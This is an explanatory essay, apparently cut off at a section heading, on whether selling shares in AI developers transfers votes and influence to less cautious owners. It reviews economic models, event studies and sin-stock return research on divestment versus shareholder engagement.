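# Does divesting from AI developers hand control to less cautious owners?

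## Selling shares, voting rights and the claim under test

Divestment, or exit, means selling an investment, or refusing to buy it, because of what the company does. The alternative is engagement, or voice, in which the investor keeps the holding and uses votes, proposals or private talks to change the company's conduct. Investors who worry about advanced AI and own shares in the companies building it face this choice. A common argument for keeping the shares is that selling merely passes them, and their votes, to someone who worries less.

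Suppose a pension fund owns 1 percent of a listed company, meaning one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. The company is worth $100 billion. The fund decides that the company is dangerous and sells its stake for $1 billion. That money goes to the fund, less a broker's fee, and none of it goes to the company. The next morning, the company has the same cash, managers, staff and plans. The buyers now have a claim on 1 percent of its future profits and, if every share carries one vote, 1 percent of the votes at the next shareholders' meeting. A stake sold through an exchange will probably end up with many buyers, and the fund may never learn who they are.

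### The claim

Concern about who buys divested shares predates the AI industry. In 2020, Quigley, Bugden and Odgers reported to the University of Cambridge's council on whether the endowment should drop fossil fuels. Their report, *Divestment*, notes that some critics objected to passing ownership of oil companies, and influence over them, to investors who did not share the university's concern about the climate. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance economists Berk and van Binsbergen describe divestment as replacing one owner with another. They think it is unlikely to improve a company's governance, because the owner who leaves is the socially conscious one.

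For AI, the claim is that a sale by a safety-minded investor (one who would give up some profit to lower the risks from advanced AI) makes the company behave worse. Three links must all hold:

- The buyer is less cautious than the seller.
- The shares carry enough control to matter.
- The new owner uses that control to change what the company does.

A less cautious owner is one who would accept more risk to others than the seller would for the same profit. When an investor sells a share on moral grounds, the buyer could be an index fund, which holds every company in a market whatever it does, or another safety-minded investor who wants the vote. So the buyer's willingness to hold a share that the seller refused doesn't necessarily mean that the typical buyer is less cautious.

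Showing that the sale shifts control is harder, because one percent of the votes rarely decides anything alone. The sale could matter if a vote were close, if many cautious investors sold at once, or if the pension fund's size had given it regular meetings with the directors that many separate buyers would not get.

Even a powerful buyer with little caution may not change how the company behaves. The effect of a sale depends on what would have happened if the investor had kept the shares. If the pension fund always voted as management recommended, a buyer who does the same changes nothing, however little that buyer cares about safety. The sale does harm only if the new owner pushes the company toward more risk or the old owner had been holding it back. Most versions of the argument omit this condition, which is where a small shareholder's case for keeping its shares looks weakest.

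A related argument concerns the financial returns on shares rather than their voting rights. According to an EA Forum article on divestment, the philosopher Will MacAskill holds that selling leaves the higher returns with the least scrupulous investors, who are likely to spend them in more harmful ways. That could be true even of shares with no votes. It would be a reason to keep a profitable holding and give the proceeds away, but it does not show that the company would act differently under new shareholders.

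### Where the money goes

When investors trade existing shares with each other on the secondary market, the company receives no money. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a study of investor campaigns and global catastrophic risks, gives this as the reason divestment has done negligible financial damage to tobacco, gambling and arms companies. Campaigners mostly targeted listed shares, which trade on this market.

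In the primary market, a company raises money by selling new shares or bonds (loans that investors can trade), or by taking out ordinary loans. Both kinds of sale took place in a single offering in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The company sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold 23.6 million of theirs at the same price. Anthropic (2026) put its receipts from the new shares at about $91.6 billion. It received nothing from the existing holders' shares, which sold for nearly $2 billion. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company raised no more money when the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20.

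An investor can withhold money from the company by declining to buy new shares, at least until someone else buys them, but not by selling existing ones.

Berk and van Binsbergen explain how a sale on the secondary market can still affect the company indirectly, through the share price. To find a buyer, the seller must accept a lower price. A buyer who pays less for the same expected profits earns a higher return. That return is the company's cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer investors to raise money. When the cost of capital rises, fewer projects are worth undertaking, and the company grows more slowly.

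A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year for ever and will pay $100 for it. The cost of capital is the yearly payment divided by the price:

r = D / P = 10 / 100 = 10 percent

If divestment pushes the price down to $99, the same $10 is a return of about 10.1 percent, so the company's cost of capital has risen by about 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't affect the company's cash until it next raises money. To raise $1 billion, it would then have to issue about 10.1 million new shares instead of 10 million. A project that would earn 10.05 percent would no longer be worth building, because its return is now below the cost of capital.

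This mechanism works against the harm that the three links describe. The same sale could give votes to a worse owner and make the company's expansion slightly more expensive, so estimating the net effect means estimating both. That effect depends heavily on whether the share price falls by 1 percent, as in the example, or by a tiny fraction of that. If the price hardly moves, an investor who sells rather than stays gives up a vote and puts almost no financial pressure on the company.

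### Where the votes go

Control rights are the powers to elect directors and to vote on or block major decisions. They do not always match the amount of money invested, because many companies issue more than one share class, each with its own voting and economic rights. Technology companies commonly do this to protect founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which gives Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares in Meta as an example.

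Unequal voting rights can sharply reduce a small holder's influence. If the founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one, they hold 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. The pension fund's single share is still 1 percent of the company's equity but only about half a percent of the votes, and the outside shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together. Whoever buys the fund's share gains the right to speak at the annual meeting but no power to overrule the founders. Some shares carry no vote on ordinary matters, including the class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns mainly to strategic business partners.

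An investor's sale of shares also differs from an asset sale, in which the company itself sells a plant, an oil field or a business unit. When an oil company sells a field, the company receives the money, and the buyer takes over the field and decides how fast to pump and whether to repair leaks. When a pension fund sells shares in the oil company, the company still runs the field. People often call both kinds of sale "divestment". If an oil field got dirtier under a new operator, that is some evidence of what less cautious owners do with full control, but it doesn't show that a buyer of 1 percent of a company's shares has any control.

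### What each kind of evidence can test

No single kind of study settles whether divesting hands control to less cautious owners. Economic models estimate how prices and holdings change when a given fraction of investors divests. Event studies test those price predictions against real divestments by comparing how a share price moved around an announcement with the move expected from the wider market. Shareholder records can show who bought the shares. None of these sources shows whether or how the new owners voted.

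Research on lenders and investors who refuse new money covers the primary market and tests whether the borrower found the money elsewhere. Studies that track sold plants and oil fields start from sales where control clearly changed hands, and examine the buyer's caution and conduct. Studies of engagement measure what a seller gives up, which is little if votes and private talks seldom moved the company. Case histories can follow a sale from the seller's decision to the company's later behaviour, though it is usually hard to say what the company would have done without the sale. Experiments and surveys measure divestment's effect on opinion, and through opinion on politics, which is outside the three links. For AI companies, researchers can answer much of the question about control from charters and shareholder lists before having to guess at a buyer's motives.

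### The campaigns behind the evidence

Earlier divestment campaigns prompted most of this research. In the 1980s, students and other activists pressed investors to divest from companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, and by the 1990s campaigns were also targeting tobacco and arms companies. The fossil-fuel campaign started at American colleges in 2011. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database*, the movement's public tracker, listed 1,731 institutions worth about $40.76 trillion in September 2026.

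That sum is the total assets under management of every institution that has committed to some level of divestment, not the value of the shares sold. Stand.earth, the advocacy group that manages the database, gave that definition to CleanTechnica for *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). The campaign group 350.org said of an earlier total, in its press release *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015), that some pledges covered only coal or tar sands and that patchy disclosure made it difficult to track how much money had actually been divested.

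Cambridge shows how wide the gap can be. The university was on the pledge list by May 2020 because it had blacklisted coal and tar sands. Its endowment fund held about £3.5 billion, and Quigley and colleagues report that 2.8 percent of it was in fossil-fuel companies at the end of 2019. Selling all of those holdings would have moved only roughly £98 million. The dollar total is also slow to reflect new pledges. CleanTechnica reported 1,667 institutions and $40.76 trillion in November 2025; the database has since added 64 institutions, but the total has not changed. The number of institutions is a fair guide to how far the idea has spread, but neither figure shows how many shares were sold or who bought them.

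Many campaigners would not mind, because depriving companies of money was seldom their main aim. Kemp and colleagues say campaigns usually aim to take away an industry's social licence to operate, so that governments find it easier to regulate. They name advanced AI as a possible next target. On this view, divestment could succeed even if the shares went to a less cautious owner, as long as the public refusal did more good than the lost votes did harm. The three-link claim therefore can't settle on its own whether to sell. Even if it is false, investors would still need some reason to think that selling does good.

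### What an AI investor might own

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, and a supplier is one that provides developers with chips, computing capacity, data centres or finance. What a sale transfers depends a good deal on whether the investor holds shares in a developer or a supplier.

Some AI developers are part of large listed technology companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Shares in these companies are easy to sell, but they are as much a stake in a search or advertising business as in an AI laboratory. Newly listed developers, such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, offer a more direct stake. SpaceX pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company and raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

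OpenAI was still a private company when it filed confidential paperwork for a listing that same month. It had not set a date for the listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gave the company's value as $852 billion. Shares in a private developer do not trade on an exchange, so a holder who wants to sell has to find a buyer. That seller at least knows who the buyer is, unlike the pension fund in the example.

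Chipmakers that supply AI developers can also own part of them. In November 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among seven companies that together bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. An Nvidia shareholder therefore indirectly owns a small stake in Anthropic that carries no vote.

Finally, lenders finance data centres and the equipment inside them. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and, Zinner reports, offers financing to help it pay the rent. Lenders have no shareholder vote, but a loan contract can set conditions on when the borrower gets the money. Quigley and colleagues found that most new finance for the fossil fuel industry comes from bank loans and bonds, and that some state oil companies sell bonds to investors who could never buy their shares. That pattern may not apply to AI developers, at least for now.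 Anthropic alone raised over $117 billion from new shares in its November offering and the private sale alongside it.

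## What economic models predict when investors leave

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others have to hold more of them. Most economic models of divestment calculate how far the price must fall before those others will buy. These models can't identify the buyers of a particular stake, but they show what would have to be true for a sale to change how a company behaves.

### What buyers charge for taking the shares

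Berk and van Binsbergen divide the stock market into clean and dirty companies. Ethical investors hold only clean shares, while everyone else cares only about risk and return. When the ethical investors sell, the others end up with more dirty shares than they would have chosen. A bad year for dirty companies now hurts these investors more, so they want a higher expected return.

How much higher depends on four things. The market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, measures what they charge for bearing risk in general. The ratio of ethical wealth to other wealth, together with the dirty companies' share of the market, determines how many unwanted shares each remaining dollar must absorb. The last input is the correlation between clean and dirty shares, which equals 1 if their returns move in lockstep. Its square is the fraction of the dirty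 shares' risk that a buyer can cancel out by adjusting holdings of clean shares. Buyers charge only for the rest:

change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × (ethical wealth ÷ other wealth) × targeted share of the market × (1 − correlation²)

Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6 percent. They assume that ethical investors hold 2 percent of total wealth, which is the share of mutual fund money in funds with environmental or social goals. They classify companies as dirty if they are in the broad US index from the index provider FTSE but not in its ethical version, FTSE4Good. These companies make up 27 percent of the market by value, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the clean companies over five years.

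6% × (2 ÷ 98) × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

That is about 0.45 basis points; Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44, and rounding probably explains the gap. A dirty company considering a $10 billion project would need to earn roughly $440,000 more a year from it than before. That would rarely change the decision if the project was expected to return $1 billion a year.

The effect is small because there are few ethical investors and because clean shares are close substitutes for dirty ones. Even if clean and dirty shares were uncorrelated, the formula would give only 3.3 basis points. Industry groups that promote ethical investing put its share of wealth as high as 33 percent, which would raise the effect to 10.6 basis points, or $10.6 million a year on the same project. Defining dirty companies instead as those that no socially conscious mutual fund held gives 0.79 basis points. In their summary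 of the work, Berk and van Binsbergen argue that ethical investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. At 80 percent, the formula gives nearly 0.9 percentage points. The formula would need new inputs for AI companies, whose share of the market and correlation with other shares could be quite different.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices. They used quarterly returns and FTSE index membership from 2002 to 2021 to test how prices changed when a company joined or left FTSE4Good. Joining raised the share price by about a quarter of 1 percent (24 basis points), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a share priced to return 10 percent a year forever, a price change of that size would move the cost of capital by only about 2.4 basis points. They also found no consistent difference in average returns between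 members and non-members.

This fits the formula, but it is a weak test of what a large campaign could do. Vanguard's fund, the largest tracking the index, held $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion. So joining the index added little demand for a company's shares.

Berk and van Binsbergen's model does not involve voting. They believe the more socially conscious owner is the one who leaves, which bears on the first step in the argument that divestment hands control to less cautious owners, but this belief is not a result of the model. They recommend buying shares and using the votes, up to a majority stake if necessary, or paying for worthwhile projects that would lose money and that nobody else would fund. They think refusing to finance a profitable project does little because plenty of other investors will finance it.

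### How many investors must leave before a company reforms

A small rise in the cost of capital could still matter if a company could reverse it cheaply by behaving better. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner built the first formal model of this in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). In their model, green investors won't hold a polluting company's shares unless it pays to clean up. Until then, only indifferent investors hold the shares, at a lower price. Managers who want the highest share price clean up once the discount exceeds the cost of doing so. Using figures they thought realistic, the three economists found that green investors needed more than 20 percent of the money in the market before any polluter reformed. They put the actual share at no more than 10 percent.

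Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, derive a similar formula, which shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose there are N polluting companies and a fraction μ of investors pledge to hold only clean ones. The number that clean up is

clean companies = μN − Kμ(1 − μ)

K is the cost of cleaning up divided by the price cut that would persuade investors as a whole to hold one more company's shares. If investors will take extra shares at a tiny discount, K is large.

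Suppose there are 100 companies and K is 125. If 20 percent of investors sign the pledge, the formula gives 20 − 20 = 0, so no company reforms. About four companies reform if 30 percent sign, and about 19 if half do. Below 20 percent, the indifferent investors buy the shares at a discount so small that avoiding it would not cover a company's cost of cleaning up. If K is 1,000, the threshold for reform rises to 90 percent.

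Selling the shares of one company among many similar ones has no effect in this model. The indifferent investors buy those shares, the divesting investors buy shares in other dirty companies, and prices do not change. An investor who sells shares in one AI developer to buy shares in a close competitor might come near this case, though real companies are never perfect substitutes.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner assume that green investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies. Broccardo and colleagues ask whether investors who care about consequences would choose to refuse them. Their model gives each investor a weight between 0 and 1 for how much they value other people's welfare relative to their own. Their example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have paid $19 million to incinerate the toxic chemical PFOA but instead polluted the Ohio River, at a cost to society of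 about $350 million.

If every company faced DuPont's choice, and no investor would give up more than about 4 cents to spare other people a dollar of harm, nobody would divest. An investor who sells alone loses part of the return and changes the number of clean companies too little to justify the loss. The more investors divest, the more each further sale achieves, so a large fund's exit can lead others to divest if some of them care enough about the harm. The same process can also push companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

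These threshold models leave out all three links of the claim about control. In these models, managers respond only to the share price, regardless of who the shareholders are. The prediction therefore depends on managers who want a high share price now and on investors who can make a public pledge and keep it. Broccardo and colleagues note that divestment would work even less well if others couldn't see the pledges or if investors could back out of them.

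A pledge to return when a company reforms is also different from a promise never to own anything in its industry. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares blanket exclusion with "tilting", in which the investor buys only the companies in a harmful industry that have taken steps to reduce the harm. Tilting gives a company a reason to take those steps, because its share price rises when the investor buys in. But a higher share price also helps the company expand in a harmful industry.

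Suppose a company's reforms cut the harm from each unit of output by 30 percent and attract cheaper capital, which lets it produce 10 percent more. Total harm falls to 77 percent of its old level (0.7 × 1.1). If the reforms cut harm per unit by only 5 percent, total harm rises to 104.5 percent, and the investor should have stayed away. So the case for holding the best company in a bad industry depends on how much its reforms reduce harm compared with how much the new capital increases its output. The investor must also be able to tell real reforms from announcements, and invest enough to influence the company.

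An investor choosing the most careful AI developer would find this test hard to meet, since cheaper capital could help that company build more powerful models sooner. Blanket exclusion doesn't even give companies a financial reason to become more careful, because nothing they do can win the investor back.

### When shareholders would vote for the safer choice

Broccardo and colleagues think that votes would usually do better than sales. In their model, shareholders hold a binding vote on whether the company should clean up. Each shareholder compares a personal loss with the benefit to everybody else:

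vote for the clean choice if weight on others × (harm avoided − cost to other shareholders) > own share of the cost

An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market owns about one hundred-millionth of every company. That investor's share of DuPont's $19 million bill would have been 19 cents, against a net gain to other people of about $331 million. Almost any concern for others is enough to make such an investor vote for cleaning up. If most shareholders are like this, the company cleans up whenever the harm is greater than the cost, which is what a benevolent planner would choose.

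The result depends on several conditions. Most votes must belong to shareholders who care at least slightly about others. These shareholders must be well diversified, keep their shares, know how large the harm is and vote as if their own vote could be decisive. The company must then do what the vote decides. Voters must also weigh the cost of the clean-up against the harm, or they will vote for measures that cost more than they save. If most voters care only about themselves, voting achieves nothing, and divestment does at least as well. Someone also has to pay to put the question on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues expect specialised green funds to do that because it would attract customers.

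The DuPont example complicates the idea of a less cautious owner. The Bronfman family held about 20 percent of the company in 1984, so its share of the bill would have been $3.8 million. It would have preferred to pollute unless it gave other people's welfare a weight of about 1 percent or more. This calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family was involved in the decision. If the family had sold to thousands of diversified savers who cared a hundredth as much about strangers, the buyers could still have voted against pollution that the family would have voted for. An owner's conduct therefore depends on the size of its stake as well as its altruism, and the first link can fail even when the buyers are less altruistic than the seller.

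Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Good by Doing Nothing?*, found evidence that owners with no particular social aim can improve a company's conduct. They studied companies that joined any of 55 newly created share indexes in 30 countries, which brought in index-tracking funds as owners. Environmental scores rose and carbon emissions fell, especially among heavy emitters. Share prices also reacted less to earnings announcements once index funds owned more of the company, which took some pressure off managers to meet short-term profit targets, and capital spending and green patents rose. Shareholder voting does not seem to have caused the environmental improvements. These findings bear directly on the third link, because companies' behaviour changed after their owners did, but in the opposite direction from the one the claim predicts.

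Sales can still do harm when a vote is close. Suppose mildly altruistic investors hold 52 percent of the votes in a company. If holders of 3 percent sell to people who care only about profit, the altruists lose their majority and the company stays dirty. If the altruists had started with 70 percent, or with 30, the same sale would not have changed the outcome. In the voting model, the harm from divestment therefore depends on how close the altruists' share is to half, which an individual seller may not know.

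*Exit vs. Voice* (2020), a research summary published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, acknowledges that shareholder engagement is infeasible at a company like Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes, or at a privately held company like Koch Industries. It also says that US rules on shareholder votes limit outside investors' influence over company policy.

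### Who gets richer, and what managers are paid for

Selling may also change which investors have money in later years. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015) models two companies with the same expected profits, one of which harms the public. Moral investors refuse to own the harmful company, so amoral investors must hold all of it. As in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, the discount on its share price grows with the ratio of moral to amoral investors and shrinks as the two companies' returns become more correlated.

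Davies and Van Wesep illustrate the effect on returns with an example in which half of all investors are moral, each company's shares have an expected payout of $1, and the two payouts are unrelated. Under their assumptions about risk, the harmful company's shares cost 75 cents and the other company's cost 87.5 cents. An amoral investor can therefore expect a 33 percent return on the harmful company, while a moral investor can expect 14 percent on the other. If both groups start with equal wealth and keep reinvesting, the amoral group's share of the total eventually approaches 100 percent. The discount on the harmful company's shares then disappears, because moral investors hold almost none of the wealth.

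This is a version of MacAskill's worry that the returns go to the least scrupulous investors. It strengthens the first link over time, since the typical shareholder becomes less moral even if nobody's character changes. But it depends on a large discount. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right about the price effect, buyers gain an extra 0.44 basis points a year, so their holding would be less than half a percent larger after a century. Critics can't reasonably argue both that divestment barely moves the share price and that it makes unscrupulous investors rich. A discount large enough to shift much wealth would also put real pressure on the company.

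Whether managers respond to that pressure depends on how the company pays them. Davies and Van Wesep point out that cleaning up costs money, so a bonus tied to profit discourages it. Paying managers in shares can be worse, because boards often award a fixed dollar value, and managers then get more shares if the price is low on the day of the award. They cite a 2013 study of 190 large US companies in which 90 percent had guidelines for share grants, and about three-quarters of those fixed the dollar value.

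With the prices above, a manager of the harmful company who receives $1 million of shares at 75 cents can expect them to pay out $1.33 million. Suppose cleaning up costs 2 cents a share and brings the moral investors back. The share price is then 85.5 cents and the expected payout is 98 cents a share, so $1 million of shares can be expected to pay out only $1.15 million. The manager does better by leaving the harm in place. Stock options have a similar effect because their payout depends on how far the share price rises after the award.

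This result concerns the third link, whether the company changes its conduct, though the cause is the pay scheme rather than the new owners' actions. It depends on when the manager gets the shares. A manager who already owns a large stake and wants to sell soon would prefer a high price now, so a big enough campaign could persuade them to reform. Many founders are probably closer to this case than to that of a hired manager awaiting the next share award.

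Taken literally, the model also implies that a manager would gain by wasting the company's cash just before an award, because that lowers the starting price and raises the percentage return. Davies and Van Wesep call this motive implausible and set it aside. They also leave out the stigma of being a divestment target and the cheaper capital available to companies that reform. They say their results are not the final word on divestment.

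### The case for selling a little

The models so far mostly compare large campaigns with doing nothing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for much smaller sales in a blog post, *Analyzing divestment* (2019), and on a podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019). He argues that an investor who already holds the best available mix of shares loses almost nothing by selling a few, because the mix is still nearly the best. The loss grows with the square of the amount sold, while the effect on the company grows in proportion to it. Selling a tenth of a holding therefore has a tenth of the effect of selling it all, at a hundredth of the cost.

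The following rough figures are based on Berk and van Binsbergen's model, although neither they nor Christiano published them. Suppose an investor has $1 million in the US market, including $270,000 in dirty companies. Selling all the dirty shares would make the investor less diversified, which is as bad as a certain loss of about $300 a year. The dirty companies would have to offer about $600 a year more in total returns. Selling only $27,000 of the shares would cost the investor the equivalent of $3 a year and raise the required return by $60 a year.

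Those sums are tiny, but the ratio in the second case is 20 to 1. That ratio stays the same if clean and dirty shares become closer substitutes, because buyers then offset more of the sale but the seller loses less by leaving, and the two changes cancel out. Christiano made this point to Wiblin in answer to the common objection that other investors will simply buy the shares. He said they do, but each extra share makes their portfolios riskier, so they won't offset the sale completely.

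Christiano suggested a fund that would bet against the worst companies and buy similar ones that behave better. For example, it could sell borrowed shares in a poultry producer with poor animal welfare and buy shares in a competitor that treats its animals better. Because the two stocks would mostly rise and fall together, the investor would take on little risk. Christiano imagined putting about 0.1 percent of his own wealth into such a fund. He had not done the analysis carefully, and he expected the total effect to be much smaller than campaigners often assume, but still worth the low cost.

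The practical costs don't shrink in the same way. In the podcast, Wiblin says an ordinary Vanguard fund charges 0.074 percent, and Christiano says paying 0.1 percent for an ethical equivalent would make divesting not worthwhile. On $1 million, the difference is $260 a year, far more than the $3 that the small sale costs in lost diversification or the $60 of pressure it puts on the companies. The time spent choosing which shares to sell could easily be worth more than either.

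A critic commenting on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepted that the first dollar of divestment is free but doubted that this mattered much. The critic argued that costs rise with every further dollar, that a special fund would be expensive to set up, and that few people would want it. A company with plenty of cash from sales may also not care about its share price. The critic preferred mission hedging, which means owning shares that do well if a problem gets worse, so that there is more money to give away when it is most needed. This reply shows why divestment can have a very good ratio of benefit to cost and still achieve very little, though it doesn't refute Christiano's claim about the first few shares.

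Christiano's calculation also leaves out votes. An investor who sells a tenth of a holding gives up a tenth of its votes, so any lost influence grows in proportion to the sale, as does the pressure on the company. If each vote does more good than the price pressure from selling the share, selling even one share is a mistake. Christiano's argument for selling a few shares still holds when a founder can outvote everyone else, because the lost votes have very little influence.

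## Measured effects on share prices and shareholders

Economists have tested the models' predictions on real campaigns by tracking share prices around announcements and calculating what unpopular shares earned over several decades. Fewer studies use shareholder records to trace who ends up with the shares.

### How an event study works

An event study uses the months before an announcement to estimate how closely a share normally follows the market:

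expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose an oil company's shares have no drift and usually move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. On the day a university promises to divest, the market rises 0.5 percent and the oil shares rise only 0.1 percent. The expected rise was 0.6 percent, so the abnormal return is −0.5 percent. Researchers average this figure over many companies and announcements, and often sum it over several days.

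Event studies work best when the news is a surprise, but divestment decisions often follow long public debates. If traders thought a pledge was 80 percent likely, 80 percent of its effect would be in the price before the announcement. Measuring price changes over more days captures some of that early movement but also picks up the effects of more unrelated news.

Unrelated news also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose an industry's shares typically move 1 percent relative to the market on an ordinary day. Averaging 24 announcements cuts the typical error to about 0.2 percent (1 ÷ √24), so a study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 percent. The 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated would lower the price of a share with a 10 percent expected return by about 0.04 percent, which would take roughly 2,000 announcements to detect. Adding more companies from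 the same industry helps much less, because the same news moves them all. When an event study finds nothing, the true effect could be zero or several times larger than the model predicts.

### The South African boycott

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the boycott of apartheid South Africa. They looked at announcements of new laws and shareholder pressure, and at companies' announcements that they were ending their business there.

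"The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets ..." found that the boycott had little discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. The paper attributes this to how little business these companies did there. If a company earns 1 percent of its profits in a country, losing all of that business should cost shareholders only about 1 percent of the value of their shares. The result is therefore a poor guide to campaigns against a company's main product, such as cigarettes or AI models.

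According to *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009), the study also found weak evidence that institutions increased their holdings in companies that left South Africa. If that is right, the companies changed their conduct before their shareholders changed, whereas the claim about less cautious owners assumes that the shareholders change first. The finding also fits Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model, in which ethical investors come back when a company reforms.

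### Announcements about fossil fuels

Dordi and Weber (2019), in *The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price of Fossil Fuel Stocks*, applied the method to 199 of the largest listed coal, oil and gas companies. They chose 24 events from 2012 to 2015: thirteen pledges, five endorsements by public figures and six campaign events. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved from the preceding 250 trading days, using a world share index to represent the market.

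On the day of the event, the shares fell an average of 0.127 percent more than expected, or $127 million for a company worth $100 billion. Over three days, from the day before to the day after, the fall was 0.327 percent. Over 21 days it was about 0.8 percent, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dordi and Weber conclude that divesting investors can influence the share prices of the companies they target, but that the overall effect is short-lived.

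Even the short-term effect is open to doubt. Dordi and Weber used a one-sided test, which counts only falls as evidence. With the more usual two-sided test, neither the one-day nor the three-day result would quite reach the standard 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Their results for single events are also suspicious. Fossil-fuel shares rose by 0.9 percent in the three days around Global Divestment Day in February 2015, and the test statistic for that rise was larger than for all but one of the falls. A worldwide day of protest is unlikely to have made the industry more valuable, so the test is probably picking up ordinary industry news rather than the effect of an announcement.

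Dordi and Weber found that longer-lasting falls in fossil-fuel shares began in September 2014, with a climate march in New York and a divestment pledge by a Rockefeller fund. They suggest that investors' attitudes had shifted, but falling oil prices are an obvious alternative explanation. The two events were one trading day apart, so their 21-day windows are almost the same and show similar falls, of 4.2 and 4.6 percent. The price of oil roughly halved in the second half of that year, and comparing the shares with a world index does not remove the effect of an oil shock. In November, a large Norwegian pension fund promised to drop coal companies, and fossil-fuel shares barely moved over three days but fell 5.7 percent over 21. Three days after that promise, the oil exporters' group OPEC decided not to cut production, which sent oil prices sharply lower.

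Some pledges may have had larger effects because many people heard about them. A team from Harvard and from business schools in Brussels and Stockholm studied pledges that spread widely on social media, according to Gas Outlook, an energy news site. Ireland passed a law in 2018 requiring its strategic investment fund to divest, and the fund sold €72 million of shares in 38 fossil-fuel companies. As the news spread, shares in the 40 largest American fossil-fuel companies lost 3.1 percent of their value, or about $14 billion.

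A sale of €72 million spread over two years could hardly have caused the price fall by pushing unwanted shares onto other investors. If the pledge caused it, traders must have read the pledge as a sign of something bigger, such as tougher laws or more sales to come. Such a drop would support campaigners who want to make regulation easier to introduce, but it would mostly reflect expectations about the industry's future and would not show that the companies' cost of capital had risen.

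### What shunned shares earned over forty years

Investors have avoided tobacco, alcohol and gambling for much longer than fossil fuels. Long-run returns on these shares might show a lasting discount that a one-day price movement would not show.

Hong and Kacperczyk compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with companies selling food, soft drinks, entertainment, meals and hotel rooms. From 1965 to 2006, the shunned shares earned 26 basis points a month more, after adjusting for market movements and for the higher returns that small companies, cheap shares and shares that have recently done well tend to earn. A second method gave 29 basis points. Without tobacco, which had unusual legal risks and possibly some lucky verdicts, the figure was 21. The shunned shares were also 15 to 20 percent cheaper relative to measures such as the book value of the companies' assets. In Canada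 and seven European markets, similar companies beat other shares by about 2.5 percent a year, though the statistical evidence there was weaker.

An extra 26 basis points a month is about 3.1 percent a year, roughly 700 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for dirty companies in general. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute it partly to investor neglect and partly to the risk of lawsuits. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, think neither explanation can readily account for it. They call the extra return a boycott risk premium and find that its financial impact extends beyond the companies investors shun.

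Later researchers asked whether these companies earned higher returns simply because they were good businesses. In every industry, companies with high profits and those that expand cautiously have tended to earn higher returns than standard models predict. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) accounted for both patterns, using American data on alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies from 1963 to 2016. Adjusted only for market movements, the shares earned an extra 0.47 percent a month. With further adjustments for profitability and investment, the extra return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same in Europe and worldwide, while Japan had no significant extra return to explain.

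Blitz works for the asset manager Robeco, but other researchers have found similar results. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes work by Richey in which an extra return of 2.5 to 2.9 percent a year fell to 0.1 percent after the same adjustment. A later study, summarised by the investment website The Evidence-Based Investor, found the same pattern before and after the Paris climate agreement.

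This makes a large boycott effect much less plausible, although it may not rule one out. A company that finds it expensive to raise money will probably expand more cautiously. If tobacco companies invest so little partly because investors refuse to buy their shares, adjusting for low investment removes some of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. Blitz and Fabozzi checked whether a portfolio of shunned shares could instead explain the returns of profitable and cautious companies generally, and it couldn't. But the shunned industries made up only about 2.5 percent of the American market, so they could hardly have explained patterns across the whole market.

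The dispute matters for the worry that divestment enriches unscrupulous investors. If the extra return on tobacco shares comes from the companies' high profits and cautious investment, an investor who sells them can get it elsewhere. Blitz and Fabozzi suggest doing so by buying more shares in other companies with the same characteristics. The buyers of the tobacco shares would then have no lasting advantage over the sellers.

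### Who owns the shares that others avoid

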